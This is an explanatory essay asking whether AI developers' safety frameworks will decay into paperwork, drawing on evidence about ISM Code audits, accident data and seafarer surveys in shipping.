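# Will AI developers' safety frameworks become paperwork? Evidence from ISM Code audits in shipping

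## How the ISM Code and AI safety frameworks work

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code is the international standard for how shipping companies manage safety and prevent pollution. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it in 1993, and companies have had to comply with it since 1998. It contains few instructions about how to run a ship. Instead, each company must write its own safety management system (SMS), which sets out the procedures, checklists, records and responsibilities it plans to use to operate safely. The company must then pass audits that check whether it follows that system.

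Since 2023 the leading AI developers have adopted a similar arrangement. Each publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. The first laws and pledges requiring outside auditors for these frameworks are recent, while shipping has had audits for more than 25 years. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), by a panel of four experts, describes research on Finnish shipping companies whose documents did not match what crews did on board. Whether AI frameworks will go the same way is uncertain and depends largely on how the two arrangements work.

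### The accidents behind the Code

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured in and the ship capsized. The British government's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) gives the death toll as 193; the formal report of September 1987 records 188 confirmed deaths. British officials told IMO within weeks that they had no evidence of a fundamental fault in the ship's design. Lord Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, described the management failures as "the disease of sloppiness", and IMO's short history of the Code, *Safety management and safety culture*, includes the phrase.

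Sharma (2025), in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation*, examined IMO's records for 1987 to 1994 and found that the process leading from the *Herald* disaster to the Code was slower and more reluctant than the usual account suggests. Britain proposed that ferry companies name a person ashore with responsibility for monitoring safety, and that each ferry carry an operating manual. Other governments accepted neither proposal. The working group objected to the named person, arguing that shipping companies differ widely and that each should decide how to arrange responsibility. An association of tanker owners doubted that any new rules were needed. In October 1989 IMO adopted voluntary guidelines that left out the named person, which Britain had meanwhile made a requirement in its own law.

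Six months later, on 7 April 1990, someone set fire to the *Scandinavian Star*, a ferry sailing between Denmark and Norway, and 159 people died. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a panel appointed by the Nordic governments had found rotten lifeboats and missing or insufficient fire alarms, defects that the US Coast Guard and the ship's previous operator had both missed. *Scandinavian Star disaster* (Draper, 2024) reports that a Danish task force concluded that an inspector who boarded before the voyage would "probably or certainly" have seen that the load line certificate, which fixes how deep a ship may sit in the water, belonged to another ferry.

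In 1991 the Nordic countries proposed making safety management compulsory and, for the first time, requiring someone to verify it. Other governments agreed this time and also accepted Britain's named person and manual. Sharma concludes that the *Scandinavian Star* did more than the *Herald* to shape the rules. The timing supports this, since much the same proposals had failed two years earlier, but the fire was not the only change. Many shipping companies were also adopting the ISO 9000 quality assurance standards, under which a firm documents its own processes and auditors check that it follows them. The Nordic countries borrowed directly from those standards when drafting their text, and the Code's reliance on documents and audits owes a lot to them.

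Japan and Greece objected until the end, arguing that SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, dealt with ships and should not regulate private companies. Greece also doubted that a government could certify a company that operated in another country. IMO still adopted the Code in November 1993, and a conference added it to SOLAS in May 1994. It became compulsory on 1 July 1998 for companies operating certain types of ship, and on 1 July 2002 for most other cargo ships.

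### Goals from IMO, procedures from the company

The ISM Code requires a named person but sets few other detailed rules. In the preamble, IMO explains that it based the Code on "general principles and objectives" because companies differ too much for detailed rules. A safety management system (SMS) must contain a safety policy, instructions for safe operation, lines of authority and communication between ship and shore, and procedures for reporting accidents, handling emergencies, and conducting internal audits and management reviews. The company should also establish procedures and instructions for "key shipboard operations", with checklists "as appropriate", but it decides which operations are key and what goes on the checklists.

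The Code, for example, contains no procedure for entering an empty cargo tank, where there may be too little oxygen to breathe. A company might write its own, requiring an officer to measure the oxygen, post a second person at the hatch and sign a permit before anyone climbs in. Those steps then become rules for that company's ships, and an auditor can hold the crew to them.

The experts who wrote the 2024 study for IMO call this a "goal-based model". Its rationale is that a company is best placed to identify the risks in its own operations. In IMO's *2023 Guidelines on Implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2023), the agency goes further and advises governments against drawing up prescriptive criteria for judging an SMS, because companies would then adopt solutions that other people had prepared for them. This leaves auditors with an awkward standard. They should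 assess whether the system is effective in meeting specified objectives. Yet according to the same guidelines, nobody can determine whether an SMS is able to achieve the Code's general safety objectives beyond determining whether it complies with the Code. A question about safety easily becomes a question about compliance. (IMO is now rewriting this guidance: DNV's *IMO III 12* (2026) reports that a sub-committee began a comprehensive revision in July 2026.)

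The Code limits what companies can decide for themselves. An SMS must ensure compliance with the mandatory rules on matters such as fire safety and crewing, so a company cannot set itself lower standards. Britain's person ashore became the designated person, who has direct access to the highest level of management, monitors safety on each ship and makes sure the ship gets enough resources and support from shore. The ship's master has overriding authority over safety decisions. The company must also audit itself, on board and ashore, at least every twelve months, with up to three months' grace in exceptional circumstances. Its internal auditors should be independent of the area they audit, unless the company's size or nature makes that impracticable.

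### The certification chain

Outside checking begins when the company asks for it, and goes roughly as follows.

1. The company writes its SMS and applies to the flag State, the country in which it registers its ships. A new company can get interim certificates once auditors have confirmed that the system exists and that the company has plans for putting it into effect.
2. The company runs the system for at least three months, ashore and on at least one ship of each type it operates. It keeps records, including those of an internal audit.
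3. Auditors visit the office. Most flag States delegate this to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society, which is a body that sets technical standards for ships and surveys them. If the office passes, the company receives a Document of Compliance. It lasts up to five years, covers only the ship types it lists, and depends on a further audit every year.
4. Auditors board each ship and look for evidence that the crew is using the system. A ship that passes receives a Safety Management Certificate, also for up to five years. It needs at least one check in between. If there is only one, it falls between the second and third anniversaries, so about two and a half years in.
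5. When the ship calls at a foreign port, inspectors from that country may board it. This is port State control.

The societies follow a common rulebook, *Procedural Requirements for ISM Code Certification* (2018), which their international association, IACS, bases on IMO's guidelines. The Document of Compliance concerns the company's ability to meet the Code, while the Safety Management Certificate signifies that the company and the ship's officers "operate in accordance with the approved safety management system". The audit schedule is sparse for a claim about conduct. The yearly office audit covers records from at least one ship of each type, so a given ship can go about thirty months without an outside ISM auditor coming aboard. Between those visits, the company's internal audits have to check conduct on the ship.

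Port State control inspectors answer to neither the company nor its flag State. The IMO study describes their inspections as the "last line of defence" and also as a snapshot, less systematic and less detailed than a flag State's inspection should be. The force of port State control comes from the power to detain the ship. The British government's *Types of ISM Code Verifications* lists detentions among the grounds for an additional SMS audit, which may cover the ship, the office or both.

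An ISM auditor who finds a fault records a non-conformity, which IMO defines as "an observed situation where objective evidence indicates the non-fulfillment of a specified requirement". A major non-conformity is either a deviation that seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment and requires immediate correction, or a "lack of effective and systematic implementation of a requirement". The Code does not define a minor non-conformity; in practice, the term covers any non-conformity that is not major. Evidence of a major non-conformity is grounds for withdrawing a certificate, and a company that loses its Document of Compliance also loses the certificates of all its ships.

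In the tank example, one unsigned permit among complete ones would probably count as a minor non-conformity. If the officers never measure the oxygen, the non-conformity is major, even if every permit is signed. Auditors therefore already have the authority to fail a company whose system exists only on paper. But such a system is hard to detect, because a signed permit looks the same whether or not the officer measured the oxygen.

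### An AI safety framework in outline

A developer may worry that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Safety frameworks for such risks differ in wording, but the basic form has five parts.

The developer first writes down a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra protection becomes necessary. One threshold might be that the model gives someone with a basic science degree substantial help in producing a dangerous pathogen. The developer then needs a way to test whether the model has reached the threshold. Staff could put several hundred questions about laboratory work to the model, and could also run a trial in which some novices plan the task with the model and others with only a search engine. The developer also attaches safeguards to the threshold, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights (the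 numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). After the tests, an executive or a committee decides whether to release the model without the safeguards, release it with them, or hold it back. Finally, the developer publishes a report on what it tested, what it found and what it decided.

Much of this depends on judgement, especially the test. A model that fails a question when staff ask it once may succeed when they give it tools, more attempts or extra training. A finding that the model did not reach the threshold can therefore mean that it lacks the ability, or that nobody tried very hard to bring it out.

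The developer decides what "substantial help" means, much as the shipping company decides what goes on the tank-entry checklist. In both cases the regulated party writes the rules that others check it against, and the justification is the same. The people building a new kind of model know more about it than any government does, and a detailed rule written in 2023 could well have been useless by 2026.

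This design can fail because the written rules are too weak for the danger or because staff don't follow them. An audit that takes the rules as given can catch only the second problem. In shipping, mandatory conventions limit how weak the rules can be, and auditors must check that any change to a safety management system still complies with the Code. Far less law constrains an AI developer's framework, and the developer mostly revises it on its own authority.

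### Drift and its neighbours

People who complain that a safety system has become a paper exercise may mean quite different things, and evidence for one complaint would not establish another.

Paperwork compliance means that the required documents and records are in order but do not describe what people do. Drift is the gradual widening of the gap between documented and actual practice while the records stay in order. Drift leads to paperwork compliance, but a company can also start there by buying a manual and not following it. In policy weakening, the company rewrites a commitment so that its existing or planned practice complies. In an open breach, the company breaks a commitment that is still in force, and its own records or statements show it.

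The cases below are hypothetical.

| | On a ship | At an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paperwork compliance | Officers sign a permit for every tank entry. The oxygen meter has never left its box. | Minutes show that a committee reviewed the test results before each release. Its members sign without reading them. |
| Drift | In the first year officers measure the air every time, and by the fourth only when a tank smells odd. The permits look the same throughout. | Staff spend six weeks trying to draw dangerous abilities out of one model and four days on its third successor. Both reports describe "extensive testing". |
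| Policy weakening | Crews have stopped measuring the air in small tanks, so the company deletes that step for small tanks. | A new model is about to cross a threshold, so the developer raises the threshold. |
| Open breach | The log shows that the crew entered a tank without a permit because the ship was running late. | The developer releases a model before finishing a test its framework requires, and admits this in the report. |

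Policy weakening is the hardest of these for an ordinary audit to catch. Once the text has changed, documents and practice agree, so only someone who compares the old version with the new one will notice. A company that discovers drift is also tempted to weaken its policy, because rewriting the procedure closes the gap as surely as retraining the crew does, and costs less. A company may drop a step because experience has shown it to be useless, so not every relaxation counts as weakening. A change is more suspicious when it comes just as the old rule is about to become expensive, with no new evidence about the risk.

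### What would count as evidence of drift

The prediction to test is that, as AI safety frameworks age, developers' practices will drift further from what their frameworks and reports describe, while the records stay in order. A clean record is therefore almost useless as evidence, because we would expect one whether or not practices had drifted further.

In an invented example, an audit that reads only records passes 95 of every 100 companies whose practice matches their documents, and 90 of every 100 whose practice has drifted. A pass then barely raises the odds that practice matches, multiplying them by 95/90, or about 1.06. If the auditors also watch people work, and so pass only 30 of every 100 drifted companies but still 95 of every 100 others, a pass multiplies the odds by a little over three.

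Useful evidence has to come from something other than the records a developer prepares for its auditors. It also has to cover the same step on at least two dates, because a single mismatch between records and practice shows that a gap exists but not that it is growing. Computer logs might show that the hours spent on a test fell from model to model while its written description stayed the same. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's, might find that managers signed approvals after the releases they were supposed to authorise. Staff might describe in confidence a process that is not in the documents, and more of them might do so each year.

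The prediction would look weaker if outside assessors with that kind of access checked several generations of models and kept finding that logs, staff accounts and published reports agreed. Embarrassing entries in the records, such as a failed safeguard or a postponed release, would also count against it, because people who fill in records for show tend to leave them out. For the same reason, an open breach that the developer itself reports counts slightly against drift, however bad it is in other respects. Rewritten thresholds are evidence of policy weakening and need to be counted separately. An accident is weak evidence either way without an investigation, since people can follow a bad procedure faithfully and still come to harm.

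The most contested cases will probably be those where the developer does less work than before but might have a good reason. If a test took six weeks one year and four days in a later year, it may have become a formality, or the developer may have automated it. An outsider could not tell which from logs of hours, and would have to rerun the test at full effort to see whether the model can do something the developer reported it could not.

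## Whether the ISM Code made ships safer

The ISM Code probably made ships somewhat safer, but nobody has managed to measure by how much, because few comparable ships remained outside the Code after the 2002 deadline. Whether the Code helped comes before any criticism of the audits, because a safety system that no longer matches what the crew does can still make a ship safer than having no system.

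### What seafarers and companies reported

After that deadline, IMO asked a group of experts from governments, industry, trade unions and universities whether the Code was working. The group first looked for statistics, according to its report, IMO's *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005). The regional organisations for port State control did not reply to its request, and neither insurers nor classification societies had data that could isolate the Code's effect. Without such data or a budget for fieldwork, the group used questionnaires. It received replies from 2,959 seafarers, 89 shore staff, 39 companies and 32 of the 162 governments it approached.

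After discarding 257 spoiled or duplicate forms, the group found that 95% of the seafarers thought ships had become safer places to work, while the other 5% thought the Code had made no difference. Although 74% said the Code had made their ship's working environment a lot safer, only 57% said it had a strongly positive effect on how they did their own jobs. Almost a quarter of the companies had seen no major benefit.

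The group did not trust these results. It had expected anonymous forms to produce the full range of opinion, but hardly anyone criticised the Code, and this did not match the members' own experience of it. Shipping companies and seafarers' organisations had handed out and collected some of the forms in batches. The group concluded that supporters of the Code had been the most eager to reply, and that only researchers doing fieldwork could find out what everyone else thought. The 95% figure therefore cannot be generalised to all seafarers, but it does suggest that the Code worked well in some companies, which is roughly what the group concluded.

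A survey can avoid some of this trouble by not asking about the Code. For *A study on the effectiveness of the ISM Code*, Jung (2017) asked Korean ships' officers at a training institute to rate statements about safety culture, the shared habits and values that lead people to keep risks low, from one to five. Jung used 208 replies, 126 from officers on ocean-going ships under the Code and 82 from officers on coastal ships. The ocean-going officers averaged 3.60 and the coastal officers 3.33, a statistically significant gap. The gap was widest on whether people report mistakes and problems (3.36 against 2.90). The two groups scored about the same on communication and on how much say and responsibility crew members have for safety.

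Korean law applies a simplified version of the Code to coastal ships, so Jung was comparing officers under the full Code with officers under a reduced one, which would tend to make any real effect look smaller. But the coastal officers had also served longer, with 38% having more than 25 years of service against 12% of the ocean-going officers, and many more of the coastal officers worked on passenger ships. Veterans may judge their companies more harshly. Jung acknowledges that pay, education and welfare could also matter.

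### Ships inside and outside the Code

Between the 1998 and 2002 deadlines, passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers had to comply with the Code and most other cargo ships did not, which created something close to a natural experiment. In *Evaluating the ISM Code Using Port State Control Statistics*, Mejia (2005) compared the two groups across 2,845 inspections of foreign ships in Swedish ports. He counted every deficiency, meaning any fault an inspector recorded, reasoning that a life raft overdue for servicing is also a sign that the company's maintenance procedures have failed. He excluded 1998 because ships were rushing to comply that year, and the years after 2000 because the remaining ships were preparing to comply.

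| | Ships under the Code from 1998 | Ships not yet under the Code, or exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deficiencies per inspection, 1996–97 | 1.81 | 1.55 |
| Deficiencies per inspection, 1999–2000 | 1.62 | 1.61 |
| Detentions per 100 inspections, 1996–97 | 3.17 | 4.22 |
| Detentions per 100 inspections, 1999–2000 | 1.46 | 2.56 |

Deficiencies fell slightly on ships under the Code and rose slightly on the others, as one would expect if the Code worked, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Detentions fell by almost the same amount in both groups, about 1.7 per 100 inspections, so the Code was probably not the main cause. The counts are also tiny, with only eight detentions of ships under the Code in the second period. Mejia found a sharper change in the worst cases. The share of inspections with 14 or more deficiencies fell from 2.6% to 0.7% for ships under the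 Code, but only from 1.5% to 1.2% for the others. However, he warned that he had chosen the cutoff of 14 after looking at the data.

Mejia also reports hull damage claims at the Swedish Club, a marine insurer, and these favour the Code more clearly. The Club compared the claims records of ships under the Code with those of other ships and set the ratio for 1995–96 at 100. The ratio fell to 85 in the year before compliance became compulsory and to 67 by 1998–99, then rose to 78 by 2000–01. Early preparation could explain the drop before compliance was compulsory, but so could anything else that happened to tankers and passenger ships in those years.

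Such comparisons may also understate the Code's effect. Of the 39 companies that answered IMO's questionnaire in 2005, only 23% had no safety management system of any kind before the Code. If many of the ships the Code did not yet cover in 1999 already followed something like it, the two groups' safety practices differed less than their legal obligations did.

### Accidents before and after

Tzannatos and Kokotos (2009), in *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period*, examined 268 accidents to Greek-flagged ships between 1993 and 2006, all serious enough for the Hellenic Coast Guard to open a formal investigation. Investigators held a person responsible for 63.9% of the accidents before the Code and 51.7% afterwards. Tzannatos and Kokotos describe this as a 12.2% reduction in accidents due to the human element, but it is a fall of 12.2 percentage points in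 the share of accidents with that cause. This share can fall because other accidents have become more common.

The published percentages work out to about 76 human-caused accidents before the Code and 77 after it. But the second period was longer, roughly eight and a half years against five and a half, so the yearly number fell from about 14 to about 9. Accidents from other causes stayed at around eight a year. This comparison looks better for the Code than the published figure does, although the number of Greek-flagged ships may also have changed.

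Almost all of the change in share came from tankers and passenger ferries that carry vehicles, where it fell from 84% to 55%. On other ships it hardly moved. Yet most of the accidents in that other group involved bulk carriers, which came under the Code on the same day as the tankers. If the Code caused the improvement, it is odd that bulk carriers show so little sign of it. New rules aimed specifically at tankers and ferries would fit the pattern better. (Tzannatos repeated the 12.2% figure in *Human Element and Accidents in Greek Shipping* in 2010, but from the same set of accidents, so it is not a second confirmation.)

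Korean data covering a longer period are less encouraging. *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023) compared four eight-year periods between 1989 and 2020. Korean merchant ships had a weighted average of 143 accidents a year in the period before the Code and 127 in the most recent one, but the fall was not statistically significant. Accidents rose among Korean fishing boats, which the Code does not cover. But fishing boats are a poor control group because they do different work with different crews, and the economics of Korean fishing changed over those 32 years.

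Mok and colleagues found a clearer improvement worldwide. Adjusted for the growth of the fleet, the combined number of serious and very serious casualties fell from each period to the next after 1997. The fall is probably real, because IMO made reporting of such accidents compulsory in 2010, which should have pushed the count up. But it is hard to attribute to the Code, because the series has no period before the Code and other safety measures were improving too. Governments had rewritten the convention on seafarers' training in 1995, for example. Lloyd's List Intelligence, whose figures Mok and colleagues cite, counted 132 ship losses in 2012 and 58 in 2020, and attributed the drop to digital systems, modern construction rules and tighter supervision as well as a better safety culture.

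Accident totals are also hard to interpret because a working safety management system should lead crews to report more minor accidents. In Korea the number of less serious accidents to merchant ships rose by 58% between the last two periods, from 665 to 1,051, while the number of more serious ones fell. Either Korean ships had many more small accidents, which would count against the Code, or crews became more willing to report them, which would count in its favour. The totals alone are not enough to tell which happened.

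### Fewer injuries, more groundings

Accident totals can also hide effects that cancel out. Norway applied the Code to passenger ships in 1995, three years before the international deadline. From 2000, personal injuries on passenger ships in Norwegian waters fell considerably, while ship accidents, such as groundings, fires and collisions with quays, increased. Størkersen, Antonsen and Kongsvik (2016), in *One size fits all?*, tried to explain this by interviewing 47 people: government officials, and managers and crew members at companies that run high-speed passenger craft.

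Injuries and ship accidents can follow different trends because few injuries happen in ship accidents. Between 2000 and 2014 the Norwegian authorities recorded 2,704 injuries that led to at least three days' sick leave, and only 281 of them were connected to a ship accident. People were typically hurt while mooring, loading, cooking or doing maintenance. Written procedures suit that kind of work. A company can require protective equipment, have crews plan risky jobs and drill them for emergencies, all fairly cheaply. The crew members Størkersen and colleagues interviewed were generally satisfied with such rules.

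The effect on navigation was different. Company procedures required navigators to give the sailing their full attention, yet they also had to answer calls and emails, find replacements for sick colleagues and fill in logs. They often did this work under way because the alternative was to do it when they should have been asleep. One captain asked, "We've got the papers in order, but is it really better?" More crew would have helped but would have cost money. Norwegian counties award ferry routes largely on price and usually fine operators whose boats run late, so companies had good reason to choose procedures as their safety measures. On this account, the Code helped to prevent injuries, but the paperwork that companies built around it made groundings and collisions more likely.

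This mechanism is plausible, but the interviews do not establish it. Størkersen and colleagues asked about the Code and safe operation in general, then linked the answers to ship accidents and injuries themselves. Crews also complained about tight timetables and thin staffing, which could have caused more ship accidents even without the Code. The researchers argue that the two trends diverge too widely to be fully explained by automation, smaller crews and changes in reporting, but they did not test this. Some of the fall in injuries may be a fall in reporting, since a deckhand can hide an injury more easily than a captain can hide running a ferry aground.

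### IMO's second attempt

IMO's study of September 2024, which the Secretariat commissioned, was larger. Work began in April 2023, and the experts included a former port State control inspector and a Swedish accident investigator. They drew on 30 interviews, 65 accident reports, surveys of seafarers and recognised organisations, findings from ISM audits between 2019 and 2023, and port inspection data from the Tokyo Memorandum, an agreement among port authorities in Asia and the Pacific.

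This was a better design than the 2005 questionnaires because accident reports and inspection records do not depend on who chooses to answer a survey. IMO also describes very wide participation: flag States with 30% of the world fleet, recognised organisations with more than half of it, company representatives with more than 80%, and representatives of some 1.2 million seafarers. Those figures count the ships and people that the participants represent, and do not mean that the experts questioned nearly that many companies or crews.

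The study is more fundamentally limited as evidence of whether the Code made ships safer, because its audit data start two decades after the Code became compulsory. It has no earlier period or group of ships outside the Code for comparison, and accident reports cover only the voyages that went wrong. This evidence can show where safety management fails, but not how many accidents it has prevented. The conclusions are those of the four experts, and IMO's Secretariat and member governments have not adopted them.

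Much of the study concerns problems with paperwork, certification audits and port inspections, but participants also named benefits. The main one was that someone finally audits the managers ashore. Mejia recounts that before the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, several of the company's masters had written to head office asking for safety improvements, and the managers had ignored them. No outside auditor was responsible for asking why. Auditors can now ask at the yearly office audit to see what the company did about its masters' reports.

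That outside pressure can also help people inside the company. A Norwegian safety manager told Størkersen and colleagues that an operations manager had just asked why safety work needed money. Some of the safety managers they interviewed said the Code helped them defend such spending.

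## How safety paperwork grows

When one Norwegian bulk vessel got its first ISM system, the crew threw away their own simple sheets and replaced them with what the chief officer remembered as "23 bindings". The Code did not require this much paperwork; it lets each company decide how many procedures and checklists to have. *How deregulation can become overregulation* (Størkersen, Thorvaldsen and colleagues, 2020) tried to explain why companies write so many rules for themselves.

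Størkersen also led the earlier study of Norwegian passenger craft. For this one, the team used 2017 interviews with ten navigators at six coastal shipping companies and 35 employees of seven salmon-farming companies. The ISM Code does not apply to fish farms, but a Norwegian regulation that is also goal-based has required them to run safety management systems since 1996. The two industries have different regulators, profits and traditions, yet people in both described much the same growth in paperwork, so the cause is probably something the industries share rather than the wording of the ISM Code.

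### How a finding becomes a form

Safety paperwork often grows after an accident, a near miss or a non-conformity, because the company then has an open case and has to show that it has done something. *Role of Procedures in an Effective Safety Management System* (2024), by the ship insurer Britannia P&I, advises that an incident should "always trigger a critical review" of the procedure concerned. Such a review could lead to a shorter procedure, better equipment or another crew member on deck. Størkersen and colleagues found that companies commonly close the case by adding a procedure, which is fairly cheap and will satisfy the auditor next time. A shipping company's representative told IMO's experts that managers ashore are asked "What have you added to the checklist?" after every near miss.

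Shipping companies have an incentive to add paperwork rather than crew or equipment. An extra crew member costs wages every month, and new equipment may have to wait until the ship is next in a yard. Someone in the office can write a checklist in an afternoon, and the company can then show it to the auditor. Filling it in takes up the crew's time on every voyage, but that time doesn't appear in any budget.

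The original fault may also be minor. A chief officer on a vessel carrying fish feed told Størkersen and colleagues that the crew's voyages were all the same, but an auditor had recorded a non-conformity because the crew did not plan each one. The auditor may have been right, since weather and traffic vary even on a familiar route. But the quickest way to prove that a crew plans every voyage is to have them complete a form each time, whether or not they plan more carefully.

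Størkersen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that organisations add rules more easily than they remove them, and that new procedures hardly ever replace older ones. This is probably partly because a manager who deletes a rule will have to explain why if the accident it was meant to prevent happens. One recognised organisation told IMO that many companies still use systems designed in the late 20th century, with the requirements of that time.

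The next inspector will then ask for proof that the crew uses the new form, so the company has to keep completed copies. A missing copy can itself be a non-conformity, because auditors also check whether a company follows its own procedures. Every addition gives future auditors one more thing to find, so the paperwork can keep growing even if nothing further goes wrong at sea.

Suppose a company starts with 100 forms and adds five a year. If it never deletes any, it has 200 after twenty years. If it deletes 1% of its forms each year, it still has about 173, and the total keeps rising towards 500. Deleting 5% a year holds the total at 100. A company can therefore stop the growth by deleting a small share of its forms each year, but somebody has to have that job. The chief officer with the 23 binders said that the crew had since shrunk the system.

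### Liability, consultants and customers

Companies also write procedures for accidents that have never happened. An operational manager at a fish farm said that if something went wrong during a task with no procedure, "one gets hung". Managers who think like this will want a procedure for everything, even for the obvious. One fish farm worker mentioned a rule that only a driver with the right certificate may drive a vehicle that requires one. An internal control manager at a fish farm told Størkersen and colleagues that few people had read the procedures, and that expecting staff to use them actively was probably unrealistic.

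According to *Proceduralizing marine safety* (2016), a summary of a report by the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board, safety management systems also serve to reduce risks other than safety risks, which creates conflicting goals and makes the systems complex. Legal risk is the obvious example. A procedure meant to show a court that the company warned its crew about everything has to be complete, which makes it long and hard for a deckhand to use in the rain.

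Many coastal shipping companies do not write their own manuals. Their margins are small, so they tend to buy the cheapest ready-made system that might pass the audit. Consultants write these systems for vessels with more complicated work. A chief officer on a feed carrier complained that the ship's system "was made for a large offshore vessel", and the crew had neither the operations nor the training to match its procedures. Standard manuals are also attractive because auditors recognise their layout. Some crews cut the manual down to fit their ship, but new systems arrive often enough that others give up and carry on as before. *Production and protection*, a study of how seafarers handle pressure, also found that ships end up with too many procedures, in too much detail, when companies do not tailor the system to the vessel.

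Customers and insurers add their own requirements. IMO reports that oil companies developed separate standards for the tankers they charter partly because they lacked confidence in ISM certification. Norwegian fish farms answer to private certification bodies and insurance companies as well as the government. The private auditors visit more often than the government does, and they require extra procedures for tasks such as operating cranes and preventing fish from escaping. When several outsiders want evidence about the same job, the crew may have to record it several times. Respondents to IMO's seafarer survey complained about this duplication.

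Some of this extra work is useful, though. One fish farm manager thought the stricter private rules were good for the staff because they made people keep asking what the worst outcome could be and how to prevent it. Another said the frequent audits were a burden at first, with perhaps a hundred items to improve, but that practising small things had kept those things in mind. IMO also cites research suggesting that pressure from oil companies has led some shipping companies to operate above the legal minimum.

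Companies can also create paperwork through misunderstanding. A chief officer on a live fish carrier called much of it "self-induced" and had thrown away many binders kept only because the company wanted the notes of every safety meeting on a shelf.

Størkersen and colleagues attribute the growth in paperwork to deregulation. When governments replace detailed rules with broad goals, companies can't be sure what will satisfy an auditor, so they document everything. This is plausible, but the interviews included no comparison group working under detailed government rules, which might have produced just as much paper. The researchers also suggest that the volume of rules may end up about the same whatever the regulator does. Paperwork kept for show is older than the Code. In Baird Maritime's *Documents one, reality nil*, a columnist recalls a former employer's boast from years before port State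 control: "Our sins were many, but our paperwork was perfection".

The interview material is also weighted towards complaints, because Størkersen and colleagues selected what people had said about excessive rules and left out their good experiences, as they warn readers. Even so, in all their data they found only one company, a fish farm, with a simple system that its employees liked. The study is good evidence of how people in these industries explain the growth of paperwork, but weaker evidence of how common or large that growth is. *How should a ship's Operational Management System be designed?*, a literature review by San Cristóbal, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), also found that the Code may encourage a focus on documents, but it cites Størkersen's research, so it adds little independent support.

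### How many seafarers complain

In 2001, between the Code's two deadlines, Phil Anderson, who had worked closely with shipping lawyers for twenty years, surveyed the industry. He distributed more than 70,000 questionnaires to seafarers, ship operators and others. Nearly 3,000 came back, or about 4%, with nearly 800 written comments. In *Managing Safety at Sea*, Anderson quotes a British chief engineer who called the Code "paper eating Industrial White Wash" and a master who said that crews now had time only to write about the maintenance they should be doing. But a ferry master said the crew was definitely more aware of safety, and a tanker owner claimed to be saving a million dollars a year per ship.

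IMO's literature review lists the reasons for failure that Anderson identified in 2003. Companies had produced too much paperwork, including irrelevant checklists and procedures. They had also involved and trained seafarers too little and given ships too few resources. Seafarers' involvement matters because a company that doesn't ask its crew which forms are useless is unlikely to find out.

Anderson conceded that people who complete questionnaires may not think like those who don't. With a response rate of 4%, his survey can't be used to estimate how many seafarers disliked the paperwork. He also argued that the Code is identical for every company, so if some people found it invaluable and others found it useless, much of the difference must come from how companies apply it. That argument doesn't depend on the response rate. Anderson insisted that the Code was already working well in a number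 of companies, so its text doesn't make thick manuals unavoidable.

The complaints persisted more than twenty years later. For its 2024 *Study on the Effective Implementation of the ISM Code*, IMO recruited seafarers through an open online notice, and 1,501 active seafarers responded. Only 273 answered a question asking them to name any areas of the Code that needed improvement or revision, and the study's percentages for that question refer to those 273.

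| What respondents volunteered | People | Share of the 273 who commented | Share of all 1,501 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems with the SMS or with how ships apply the Code | 125 | 45.8% | 8.3% |
| Too much paperwork | about 75 | 27.5% | 5.0% |
| The Code has had a positive effect | 9 | 3.3% | 0.6% |

When IMO asked seafarers for weaknesses without offering a list, officers brought up the SMS and its use on board more than anything else. They mentioned long and unnecessary checklists and duplicated records, and one wrote, "How can a 29 page familiarisation form support a seafarer?!" Neither the 27.5% figure nor the 5% figure is a sound estimate of how many seafarers think there is too much paperwork. The 27.5% comes from people who chose to take part and to answer an optional question asking for faults. Nearly all of them were officers and a third were masters, who probably handle more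 forms than deckhands do. The 5% could be too low, because people who skipped the question, or used it to write about fatigue, may well dislike the forms too.

The interviews in the same study are more persuasive on this point. IMO's experts spoke to flag States, port inspectors, shipping companies and seafarers' representatives, and received answers from recognised organisations. All of these groups mentioned that safety management systems had increased paperwork. Several of them write the forms or ask to see them, so the point was not made only by seafarers, who might be expected to complain about forms.

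None of this evidence measures the length of the manuals, which Li (2024) attempted to do in *Assessing the burden of an excessive SMS size*, a master's thesis at the World Maritime University. According to IMO's one-sentence summary, which gives no page counts, the number of forms and checklists that seafarers had to complete each day affected their workload and the ship's efficiency. That supports the complaint about burden, but the evidence for growth comes mainly from people who remember having fewer forms. Measuring growth directly would require counting the forms on the same ships several years apart.

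### The case for written procedures

Some seafarers object to written procedures even when there are few of them. *Paperwork at the service of safety?* (Knudsen, 2009) studied this reluctance through the idea of seamanship. Drawing on Knudsen, *Production and protection* describes a good seafarer as someone with practical and social skills who keeps the work safe by professional judgement, without needing instructions. Such a person can feel accused of incompetence when given a checklist for a familiar job.

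DMAIB makes a more general objection, that a procedure is a static tool for a changing situation. Wind, cargo and traffic differ from day to day, so seafarers constantly have to adapt the written procedure to the job. Usually nobody notices, but after an accident, investigators compare the procedure with what the crew did, find a deviation and treat it as a cause. The company may then tighten the procedure, which makes the next deviation more likely. DMAIB recommends examining how well procedures work as a safety measure before questioning the crew's willingness to follow them.

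Missing procedures are dangerous too. Of the 65 accident reports that IMO's experts analysed, 11 (17%) identified a lack of written procedures, which the experts classed as a contributing or causal factor in every case. In 22 reports (34%), risk assessment or risk analysis was lacking. A company that cut half its manual in response to complaints could easily lose something it needed.

The experts had searched IMO's accident database for reports that mentioned safety management, so the 17% figure does not describe accidents in general. An investigator who finds that a procedure was missing will also naturally record that, even though the crew might have ignored the procedure had it existed. In 26 of the same reports (40%), people had not followed written procedures, which makes this problem more than twice as common as having no procedure. This suggests that writing more procedures would have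 helped in only a minority of cases.

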